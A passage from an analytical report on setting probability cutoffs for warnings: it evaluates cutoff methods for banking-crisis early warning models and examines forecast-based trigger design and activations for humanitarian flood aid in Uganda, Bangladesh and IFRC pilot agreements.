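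Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that Sarlin's version is too sensitive to small changes in the preference and hard to use in policy. It is sensitive, since raising μ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the cost ratio from 9:1 to 19:1 and halves the cutoff. With a base rate of 5%, the same change moves θ in Alessi and Detken's formula from 0.32 to 0.50. Part of the problem is notation, because the difference is easier to see in the cost ratios than in μ. The rest is that hardly any regulator could say which ratio is right, and Alessi and Detken's formula makes that uncertainty harder to see without reducing it.

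Sarlin and von Schweinitz note that studies often set μ near the share of tranquil quarters, about 80% in most samples. This sets the cutoff at the base rate and brings back the problem that Sarlin's version was meant to remove.

### Fixing the cutoff before seeing the data

Most studies that stated a preference estimated crisis probabilities and then searched past data for the cutoff with the lowest loss, instead of using the cutoff their preference implies. Sarlin and von Schweinitz compared this fitted cutoff with two alternatives. One is to fix the cutoff at 1 − μ in advance. The other is to weight pre-crisis quarters by μ and tranquil quarters by 1 − μ when estimating the model, then signal at 50%. At a μ of 0.8, the weighting multiplies the estimated odds by four, so a true probability of 20% comes out as 50%. The two alternatives should give nearly the same signals, but the weighted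 model's output is no longer a probability, and the model must be re-estimated for each new preference.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz tried all three on a model of systemic financial crises built by Marco Lo Duca and Tuomas Peltonen. The model uses 14 economic and financial indicators for 28 countries, with 1,729 quarterly observations from 1990 to 2010. A crisis begins when an index of market stress passes its 90th percentile for that country, and the model is meant to identify the six quarters before that. They re-estimated it every quarter from spring 2005 to spring 2009, using only what a regulator could have known at the time.

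The fitted cutoffs were unstable. At a μ of 0.8, which Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider the most realistic preference, the cutoff ranged between about 13% and 28%. A country with a steady 20% risk would have moved in and out of the warning zone even though nothing in its economy had changed. The lowest cutoff implies that a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm and the highest implies 2.6 times, although the regulator's stated ratio was 4 throughout. The jumps did not follow the frequency of crises, and Sarlin and von Schweinitz attribute them mostly to noise.

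The fitted cutoff also gave only half a year's warning of Hong Kong's crisis, while the two alternatives would have signalled it a year earlier. Across all countries, the results were more mixed.

| Weight on each miss (μ) | Miss to false alarm | Preset cutoff | Loss, fitted cutoff | Loss, weighted model | Loss, preset cutoff | Chance that preset beats fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 80% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.131 | 82% |
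| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.212 | 0.189 | 0.190 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 5% | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 59% |

The preset cutoff had the lower loss at two weights and the higher loss at the other two. The last column shows the results of repeating the exercise on 1,000 resampled versions of the past data, where the preset cutoff did better at three of the four weights.

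Relative usefulness was negative for every method at every weight. At a μ of 0.8, the fitted cutoff gave 60 misses and 132 false alarms in 351 quarters, for a loss of 0.212. Signalling in every quarter would have given a loss of 0.107. This comparison is too harsh, because signalling in every quarter looks like the better default only in hindsight. Pre-crisis quarters made up 19% of the earlier data, where never signalling had a slightly lower loss than always signalling. In the test period, never signalling would have given a loss of 0.374.

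### What went wrong in the test period

The counts can also be used to check calibration, because the preset method applied four cutoffs to the same probabilities. Subtracting the counts at each cutoff from those at the next lower one shows how often a crisis followed in each probability band.

| Estimated probability | Quarters | Followed by a crisis within six quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 32 | 12 (38%) |
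| 5% to 20% | 56 | 35 (63%) |
| 20% to 50% | 157 | 77 (49%) |
| 50% to 80% | 82 | 34 (41%) |
| Above 80% | 24 | 6 (25%) |

Crises followed less often as the estimated probability rose above 5%. Some of the highest estimates may have been right but early, since a signal in 2005 about a crisis in 2008 falls outside the six-quarter window and counts as false. Either way, no cutoff could have turned these probabilities into good warnings. The preset cutoff did better at a μ of 0.8 because it produced more signals (263 against 236) when crises were unusually common. The test is therefore weak evidence that preset cutoffs are better, though the fitted ones are clearly unstable.

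In one simulation, Sarlin and von Schweinitz drew events by the equivalent of a coin toss, unrelated to the predictors, so the true usefulness was zero and the right cutoff was 50%. With 100 observations, searching for the best cutoff gave 43% and an apparent usefulness of 0.055. With 1,000 observations it gave 47% and 0.012, and with 10,000 it gave 50% and 0.003. The banking data have 1,729 observations, but these are far from independent, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent observations would.

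In the main simulations, one of three predictors affected the chance of an event, which averaged a little under 25%. Each dataset had between 100 and 10,000 observations, half used for fitting and half for testing. As the data grew, the fitted cutoff approached 1 − μ, a value the regulator could have set in advance. On new data, the preset cutoff beat the fitted one in only slightly more than half of the runs, and in most cases the difference was not statistically significant. The preset cutoff did better on average because the fitted cutoff lost by larger margins. The 2017 working paper states that the alternatives improve performance on new data, but the journal version claims only "similar or better" performance.

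A preset cutoff relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. Sarlin and von Schweinitz acknowledge that clustered crises can bias these estimates, and that this harms a preset cutoff more than the others. If the bias is steady, a fitted cutoff corrects for it, as it would have done for the New South Wales rainfall forecasts that ran too high for years. Sarlin and von Schweinitz found some sign of this correction in a second model, which predicts currency crises in 23 emerging economies. Its fitted cutoffs were steadier, and fitting did better over a wider range of preferences. Fitting can't correct a bias that first appears in the new period, as in 2005 to 2009. Some indicators, such as the credit gap, are not probabilities, so a regulator can't preset a 20% cutoff on them. For the credit gap, the regulator has to estimate from past crises how likely trouble is at each size of gap,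 and a few dozen crises leave that estimate uncertain.

### The record of the models since

The years before 2008 were the first big test of these methods. Alessi and Detken found that the global credit gap signalled persistently from 2005 to 2007, while the global money gap did not, though both had done well on earlier booms. But the credit gap has one value for the whole world, so under a common cutoff all 18 countries got the same warning at the same time, which limited its use to a national regulator.

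Later evaluations mostly compare how well indicators and methods rank quarters by crisis risk. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Drehmann and Juselius (2013) judged indicators partly on whether their signals come early enough and stay stable. The credit-to-GDP gap and the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, did best. At the Central Bank of Ireland, O'Brien and Wosser, in *An early warning system for systemic banking crises*, built a system that accounts for the policymaker's preference between missed and false signals. Its combined indicators outperformed each raw series used to build them.

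Studies disagree on whether machine learning improves on older statistical models. Central Banking's *Researchers conduct 'horse race' of financial crisis early-warning models* describes a comparison by Markus Holopainen and Peter Sarlin in which machine learning predicted crises better than longer-established methods. *An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises*, a 2018 Bundesbank paper by Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, found the opposite. Machine-learning models often fitted past crises very closely, but a conventional logit model (the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes) did better on new data. This held for several definitions of a crisis and several preferences between missed crises and false alarms. Fitted cutoffs have the same problem, but it is worse here because a flexible method has more ways to mistake noise for a pattern.

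Beutel and colleagues also found that conventional models could have predicted many past crises, mainly from rapid growth in credit and investment, steep rises in asset prices, and external imbalances. Lo Duca and Peltonen's model has a much worse record in the test above, which may be partly because it predicts extreme market stress rather than banking crises.

Recent work has not settled whether machine learning predicts crises better than simpler models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Economic Crisis Prediction and Early Warning* (2026), a review of 47 studies, finds that older systems have limited accuracy on new data and calls machine learning a promising alternative. Bei, a researcher at the Bank of Beijing, concludes that simpler models can match or surpass more complex machine learning and are easier for regulators to understand. Many economists doubt that any of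 the models work. Alessi, Detken and Oprică, in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, trace this doubt to the 1990s models' reputation for failing on new data.

### When a warning prevents the crisis

If a warning leads a regulator to rein in lending, it may prevent the banking crisis and then be recorded as a false alarm. Flood warnings are easier to check afterwards because they don't stop the river from rising.

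Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 country-periods a 30% chance of a crisis, and regulators act every time, halving the risk. Only 15 crises follow, so the verification rate is 15% and the forecasts look twice as high as they should be. If another 20 crises came without a warning, the recorded recall is 15/35, or 43%, although without intervention the model would have identified 30 of 50 crises, or 60%.

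Recalibration is normally the right response to overconfident forecasts, but here it does harm by building the error into the model. Economists who re-estimate the model on these records will find that such conditions lead to a crisis only 15% of the time. Because that is below the 20% cutoff, the model will stop signalling, regulators will stop acting, and the next 100 such periods will bring 30 crises.

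As in the river town example with leaky sandbags, the right cutoff is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. The probability compared with that cutoff has to be the chance of a crisis if the regulator does nothing. Alessi and Detken cite estimates that the banking crises of the early 1990s cost Finland 21% of its GDP and Sweden 11%. If a spell of tighter rules cost 0.5% of GDP (an invented figure) and halved the risk, the cutoff would be about 5% for a crisis like Finland's and 9% for one like Sweden's. Using the 15% from the records as the probability would count the benefit of acting twice, once in the lower probability and again in the prevented loss.

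The cost of tightening is also hard to estimate. Alessi and Detken cite evidence from middle-income countries that booms can raise long-run growth despite the busts, by making it easier for firms to borrow. They doubt that this applies where financial markets are well developed.

The problem is probably small in the older data, because few regulators before 2008 acted on such models. It will grow as more of the data comes from countries that adjust capital rules in response to the credit gap. One remedy is to log every action that followed a signal and compare countries that acted with countries that did not at the same estimated probability. But regulators probably act where they see the most danger, so the comparison will tend to understate the benefit of acting. Nobody is likely to assign capital rules to countries at random, as the Saudi sepsis trial did with alerts on hospital wards.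 Regulators can still check intermediate effects, such as whether credit growth slowed after they tightened the rules and whether banks with more capital coped better with the next shock.

As a different check, Alessi and Detken tested whether their indicators could predict ten booms that ended without much harm. Apart from asset prices, which define a boom, no indicator predicted these well, whereas credit and several other series did help to predict the costly ones. This suggests that credit helps to identify dangerous booms in particular, not just booms in general. But some of the ten may have ended harmlessly because somebody acted in time.

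Central bankers have reasons to wait that have little to do with the cost of a crisis. Alessi and Detken note that a central banker who acts on a correct signal and prevents a crisis may still be criticized for keeping money too tight, "as the counterfactual is unavailable". Like the Devon forecaster who feared the embarrassment of issuing a red warning on a dry day, such an official will prefer a higher cutoff than the public's losses justify.

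## Forecast triggers that release disaster aid

Aid donors find it easier to wait for a disaster than to pay to prepare for one that may not come. Southern Somalia had 11 months of early warnings before the famine of 2011. During several months of urgent warnings, donors gave only 47% of the money that aid agencies had requested. Within two months of the declaration of famine, they had given more than the original request, but by then the agencies needed nearly twice as much. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed making the funding decision before the season starts. An agency writes down a forecast trigger, a list of actions and a budget, and the money is released as soon as a forecast reaches the trigger. Aid workers now call this anticipatory action.

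Some payouts will be made for disasters that never happen, which aid workers call acting in vain. The false alarm ratio is the share of payouts made in vain.

### Setting a trigger in Uganda

In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) worked through the method with the Uganda Red Cross in the country's swampy north-east, where the project had one river gauge.

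They first defined how severe a flood had to be to count, which they call the danger level. After comparing modelled river flows with disaster records and newspaper reports, they set it at the 95th percentile of daily flow. The river passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, all years with reported floods, and stayed below it in 2013 and 2014, which had none. A danger level below the 93rd percentile would have counted years without a disaster as flood years.

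Next came the actions, which had to fit the time between forecast and flood.

| Action | Days needed | Days of protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 | 30 |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 | 90 |
| Bag food and move it to high ground | 7 | 30 |

The last column affects what counts as a hit. A forecast of a flood on Tuesday is wrong if the flood comes on Saturday, but the chlorine tablets still work just as well. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore counted a hit if a flood came while the action still gave protection, and they did not repeat an action during that time. They attribute part of the forecasts' apparent skill to these long windows.

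A longer lead time allows more effective actions but relies on a poorer forecast. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* treats this as a choice between acting on limited information and waiting until only less effective actions remain.

The limit on acting in vain came from workshops. Disaster managers discussed the costs of acting successfully, failing to act and acting in vain, then said how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. They agreed on about 50% for the three actions in the table. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept a single evacuation in vain. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that people often say 50% when they don't know.

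The last step was setting the probability that would trigger aid. GloFAS, a global flood-forecasting system, runs 51 versions of each forecast, and the share of them above the danger level serves as the probability of a flood. The researchers compared 2,014 days of past forecasts with the gauge and calculated the false alarm ratio for triggers of 30%, 50% and 70%. To test how much chance could affect the results, they cut the record into 60-day blocks, built 10,000 new records by drawing blocks at random, and recalculated the ratio for each. The ratio exceeded the 50% limit in 24% of the new records at the 30% trigger, 19% at the 50% trigger and 18% at the 70% trigger.

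Those odds look acceptable, but the record contains only about 34 blocks, and resampling can't add a kind of flood season that those years lacked. The 95% intervals around the forecasts' reliability ran nearly from 0 to 1. Raising the trigger from 30% to 70% hardly reduced the risk of breaking the limit, and a higher trigger can miss more floods but never fewer, so 30% looks like the better choice. The study doesn't report recall, so we don't know how many more floods the higher trigger would miss. A limit on acting in vain has the same weakness as the Australian fire-warning targets, since an agency can meet it by never acting.

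The Ugandan trigger first released money in November 2015. The Red Cross handed out purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags, and flooding followed in one of the project areas. According to Ficchì, of the University of Reading, researchers later repeated the analysis for the Uganda Red Cross with 21 years of past forecasts and used the results to choose places, lead times and trigger probabilities.

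### When the limit conflicts with the costs

The 2015 paper also has a cost rule. An action costs C, an unprotected disaster costs L, and acting in vain costs an extra ΔC, such as the expense of taking supplies back to the warehouse. In n forecasts there are a hits, b payouts in vain and c misses. Acting is worthwhile if

L(a + c)/n > C(a + b)/n + ΔC × b/n + Lc/n,

which simplifies to

a/(a + b) > (C + ΔC)/(L + ΔC).

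The left side is the verification rate, and if ΔC is zero, this is the break-even test from earlier in this report.

Suppose an agency can spend €20,000 before a flood to prevent €200,000 of losses. Over ten years it receives 100 forecasts of a 5% chance of flooding, 40 of 15%, 10 of 30% and 10 of 60%, all calibrated.

| Trigger | Payouts | Floods caught | In vain | Spent | Losses prevented | Net saving |
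|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 40% | €0.2 million | €1.2 million | €1.0 million |
| 30% | 20 | 9 | 55% | €0.4 million | €1.8 million | €1.4 million |
| 15% | 60 | 15 | 75% | €1.2 million | €3.0 million | €1.8 million |
| 5% | 160 | 20 | 87.5% | €3.2 million | €4.0 million | €0.8 million |

The cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 10%, so the agency should release aid when the forecast probability of a flood is 15% or higher, although three in four payouts will not be followed by a flood. A 50% limit on such false alarms would rule out this trigger and leave only the 60% one, which misses nine more floods and reduces net savings by €0.8 million.

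The 5% trigger also passes the paper's rule, with a verification rate of 12.5%, but its 100 extra payouts cost €2 million and prevent only €1 million of losses. As with any break-even test, the agency still has to check whether the extra payouts prevent more losses than they cost.

The same conflict appears in a British pilot service, cited by Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, that warned emergency responders of extreme rain. It issued its lowest level of alert at a 10% chance. Flooding followed 9 of 36 such alerts in the areas studied, or 25%. Any action that prevents losses of more than four times its cost would have been worth taking after every alert. But the responders had said they could do little beyond raising awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts came true.

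### What the limit protects

Acting in vain does harm beyond the wasted supplies, and a limit is a crude way to allow for it. Donors may stop paying, villagers may ignore the next warning, and volunteers have to clear away unneeded preparations. Managers also fear blame for a payout that looks foolish afterwards. A written trigger reduces that fear because the person on duty only carries out what everyone agreed beforehand.

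ΔC can represent these costs if someone is willing to estimate them. In the invented example, an extra cost of €12,000 for each payout in vain rules out the 15% forecasts. Ruling out the 30% forecasts as well, as the 50% limit does, takes an extra cost of €57,000, nearly three times the cost of the action itself. A single limit for every action hides the differences between actions. An extra cost that high might be right for an evacuation, but it is hard to believe for soap and jerry cans, which remain useful after a false alarm, so ΔC may even be negative.

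A limited budget is a better argument for a high trigger. If €1 spent elsewhere would prevent €2 of losses, each €20,000 payout forgoes €40,000 of prevented losses, and the cutoff doubles to 20%. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a review in which most evaluations of preventive spending found that it averts at least two to four times its cost. If the money would avert four times its cost elsewhere, the cutoff is 40%, and the agency should act only on the forecasts of 60%, as the limit requires.

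How often a fund pays out depends on more than how often disasters strike:

payouts per year = disasters per year × recall / verification rate.

If two triggers each catch half of all floods, one with a verification rate of 25% pays out twice as often as one with a rate of 50%. Suppose a fund backs 21 independent agreements that pay CHF 200,000 each, and each has a 20% chance of triggering in any year. The fund should expect about four payouts a year, but to cover 96% of years it needs enough for seven, or CHF 1.4 million. If extra false alarms raise the chance to 40%, it needs enough for twelve payouts, or CHF 2.4 million.

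The same weather often causes floods in neighbouring countries, so payouts cluster. A correlation of 0.1 between the agreements would raise the number of payouts to plan for from seven to about ten. *Financing the Forecast-Based Early Action Protocols* tests how many agreements the Red Cross's emergency fund can support under different assumptions about how often triggers occur and how much they coincide.

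The pilots in Uganda and Togo had fixed funds of €100,000 and €50,000. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest releasing money from such a fund in proportion to the probability of disaster, so that a forecast of 60% releases four times as much as one of 15%. They also suggest a stricter trigger at the start of a budget period and a looser one towards the end, because each early payout uses up money that a worse flood might need later. This is a sound reason to change the trigger, unlike that of the Australian forecaster who changes the standard late in the year to meet a target.

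### The Jamuna river trigger in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has one of the best-documented triggers, which its designers have changed as the record grew. The Bangladesh Red Crescent began developing it in 2015, and the UN adopted a version for a pilot in 2020. Both versions use forecasts for the gauge at Bahadurabad, where the Jamuna enters its floodplain. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes the 2020 trigger. *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (Financial Protection Forum, 2025) and a second presentation from the same forum (2025) describe the later one.

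| Stage | Forecast | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | GloFAS, 10 days ahead | more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flow (100,000 cubic metres a second) lasting three days | more than 50% chance of a one-in-ten-year flow |
| Activation | National flood centre, up to 5 days ahead | water 0.85 metres above the official danger level for three days | water 0.85 metres above the official danger level |

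Readiness means preparing supplies and lists of recipients, and activation means handing out the aid.

The 0.85-metre trigger is based on the height of the floors in people's houses. Villagers told surveyors that they have to leave once water covers the floor, which happens at about 1 metre above the danger level. Based on records from 1964 onwards, that is roughly a one-in-ten-year flood. The designers lowered the trigger by 15 centimetres because the national forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres.

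That adjustment effectively sets the probability at which aid is released, although the national forecast gives only a single water level. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a forecast of exactly 0.85 metres means a 21% to 35% chance that the water will reach 1 metre. The trigger would then suit an action that prevents losses of three to five times its cost. But Hassan also found that forecasts four or five days ahead ran 30 to 40 centimetres too low. With that bias, a forecast of 0.85 metres means a flood of about 1.2 metres, so the chance of reaching 1 metre is well over half and the trigger requires a much higher probability than it appears to.

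Hassan also tested the 2020 triggers on the years since 1987. The readiness trigger was reached before five floods or high waters. The water then rose to the activation level in 1988 and 2019 but stayed below it in 1995, 2003 and 2004. In 2013, 2016 and 2017, the water reached the activation level without first setting off the readiness trigger. The readiness trigger's verification rate and recall were therefore both 2 out of 5, or 40%, with an interval from 12% to 77%.

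If 60 per cent of readiness alerts were in vain, they would exceed the Ugandan limit, but a false readiness alert leads only to needless preparation. When the readiness stage is missed, the agencies lose about five days, since the activation trigger can still release the money by itself.

The 2020 pilot began on 4 July, when GloFAS gave a 50% chance of a severe flood from the middle of the month. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund approved the money within four hours. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, puts the amount at $5.2 million. On the same day, the national forecast showed the river falling over the next five days. On 11 July it predicted that the water would pass the activation level on the 15th, but this happened on the 14th, so the agencies had a day less to act than forecast. The river stayed above that level for six and a half days. More than 220,000 people had received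 help by the time the water became life-threatening. In a later survey of recipients, 81% said the flood had affected them severely and 18% slightly, so hardly any of the aid went to people who didn't need it.

The river reached the trigger level more often than the designers had intended. It passed the 0.85-metre mark in eight of the years after 1988, including four between 2016 and 2020. Hassan suspects that a changing climate or silt in the river channel is the cause. On data from 1991 onwards, the one-in-ten-year level is 20 centimetres higher than on the full record. Raising the trigger by that amount would bring payouts back to the planned frequency, but the same houses would still flood. A village that floods every second year needs a lower trigger than a fund that can pay only once in ten years.

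In the second UN activation, the fund released $6.2 million on 4 July 2024, within 16 minutes of the alert according to South Asia Times' *Early Warning*. The article also cites an evaluation of the earlier activation, which found that people who received aid early were more likely to move their families and livestock to safety and lost fewer belongings. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024* (WFP, 2024) dates the 2024 activation to four days before the flood. But the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2024) dates the flooding in the north to 3 to 8 July, so "before the flood" can only mean before its peak. The aid reached 478,140 people according to the Financial Protection Forum, less than a tenth of the 5.1 million the IFRC counts as affected.

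The Red Crescent's agreement covers the same river but has a separate trigger. On 9 July its committee judged that a GloFAS forecast had met the conditions for the first stage. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update#1* (2026) reports that the forecasts never triggered the second stage and that CHF 248,188 of the CHF 259,432 budget went unspent. The false start therefore cost about 4% of a full payout, and limiting that cost is the main advantage of having two stages.

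Formally, that activation was in vain, but it began a day after a flood that had affected millions of people, so it could equally count as a missed event. The UN and the Red Crescent monitored the same river in the same week, but one recorded a success and the other a false start. The Red Crescent agreement's stated term ended on 31 October 2024. By July 2026 the Red Crescent had asked to extend it to 31 October 2026, to cover that year's monsoon while its staff worked on a version that also covers the Padma river.

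The least certain number in the cost rule is still how much harm early aid prevents compared with quick aid after a flood. The second Financial Protection Forum presentation describes a trial that randomly divides 300 villages along the Jamuna into three equal groups. One receives aid before the flood, one quickly afterwards, and one afterwards at the usual speed. If the first two groups fare equally well, a trigger after the flood would do as much good with no payouts for false alarms.

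### Late payouts and missed floods

The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers its smaller agreements. The IFRC had approved 21 by June 2025, mostly for weather hazards, each with a budget of up to CHF 220,000. Five had paid out. The hazard occurred in three of those cases (a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece), but the floods forecast for Nepal and Djibouti did not happen.

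Two of the five payouts were in vain. That 40% rate is below the Ugandan limit, but five cases are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below 50%. Timing was a bigger problem. In two of the three successful cases, action began much closer to the event than planned, so only one of the five activations gave people the full warning promised in the agreement. In Djibouti, the money from Geneva arrived seven days after the official notice, and the local Red Crescent had to start with its own funds.

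The IFRC lists false activations among the risks to the fund's finances and to the trust of communities and partners. It does not count the disasters that struck with no activation, so nobody can calculate recall from the review. Such a count would include cases like the severe floods in Pakistan in September 2025, which the review describes. The agreement there covered only the Kabul River basin, and the worst damage in the north-west came from cloudbursts outside the chosen areas. A new, larger agreement covered other rivers, and forecasts met two of its triggers on 29 and 31 August. The IFRC had not yet given final approval, so its fund could not pay, and the German Red Cross and Germany's foreign ministry financed the action instead. A lower probability cutoff would not have fixed the limited coverage or the missing approval.

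Flash floods leave even less time to act. On 28 April 2026 the agencies in Bangladesh confirmed that the trigger in a draft agreement for flash floods had been reached at Moulavibazar, in the north-east. WFP reports that by then the river had passed the danger level and the crop fields were under water.

Numbers of people reached can hide such delays. The five IFRC activations reached 176,736 people, but 108,217 of them received only a warning on social media. Bangladesh's Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026) also counts people who will receive only a warning together with those who will receive cash in its targets. A warning is cheap enough to justify a very low cutoff, while cash needs a higher one, so a combined total is little help in judging either cutoff.

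The IFRC review recommends making clear whether a national society may activate without meeting its formal trigger. Allowing this might have helped where the forecasts missed a danger that local staff could see. But the back-tests in Uganda and Bangladesh assume that the same forecast always leads to the same action. If staff can override the trigger, the back-tests no longer show how often they will act in vain, and the agency would have to record each override separately to find out whether staff judgement works better than the trigger.
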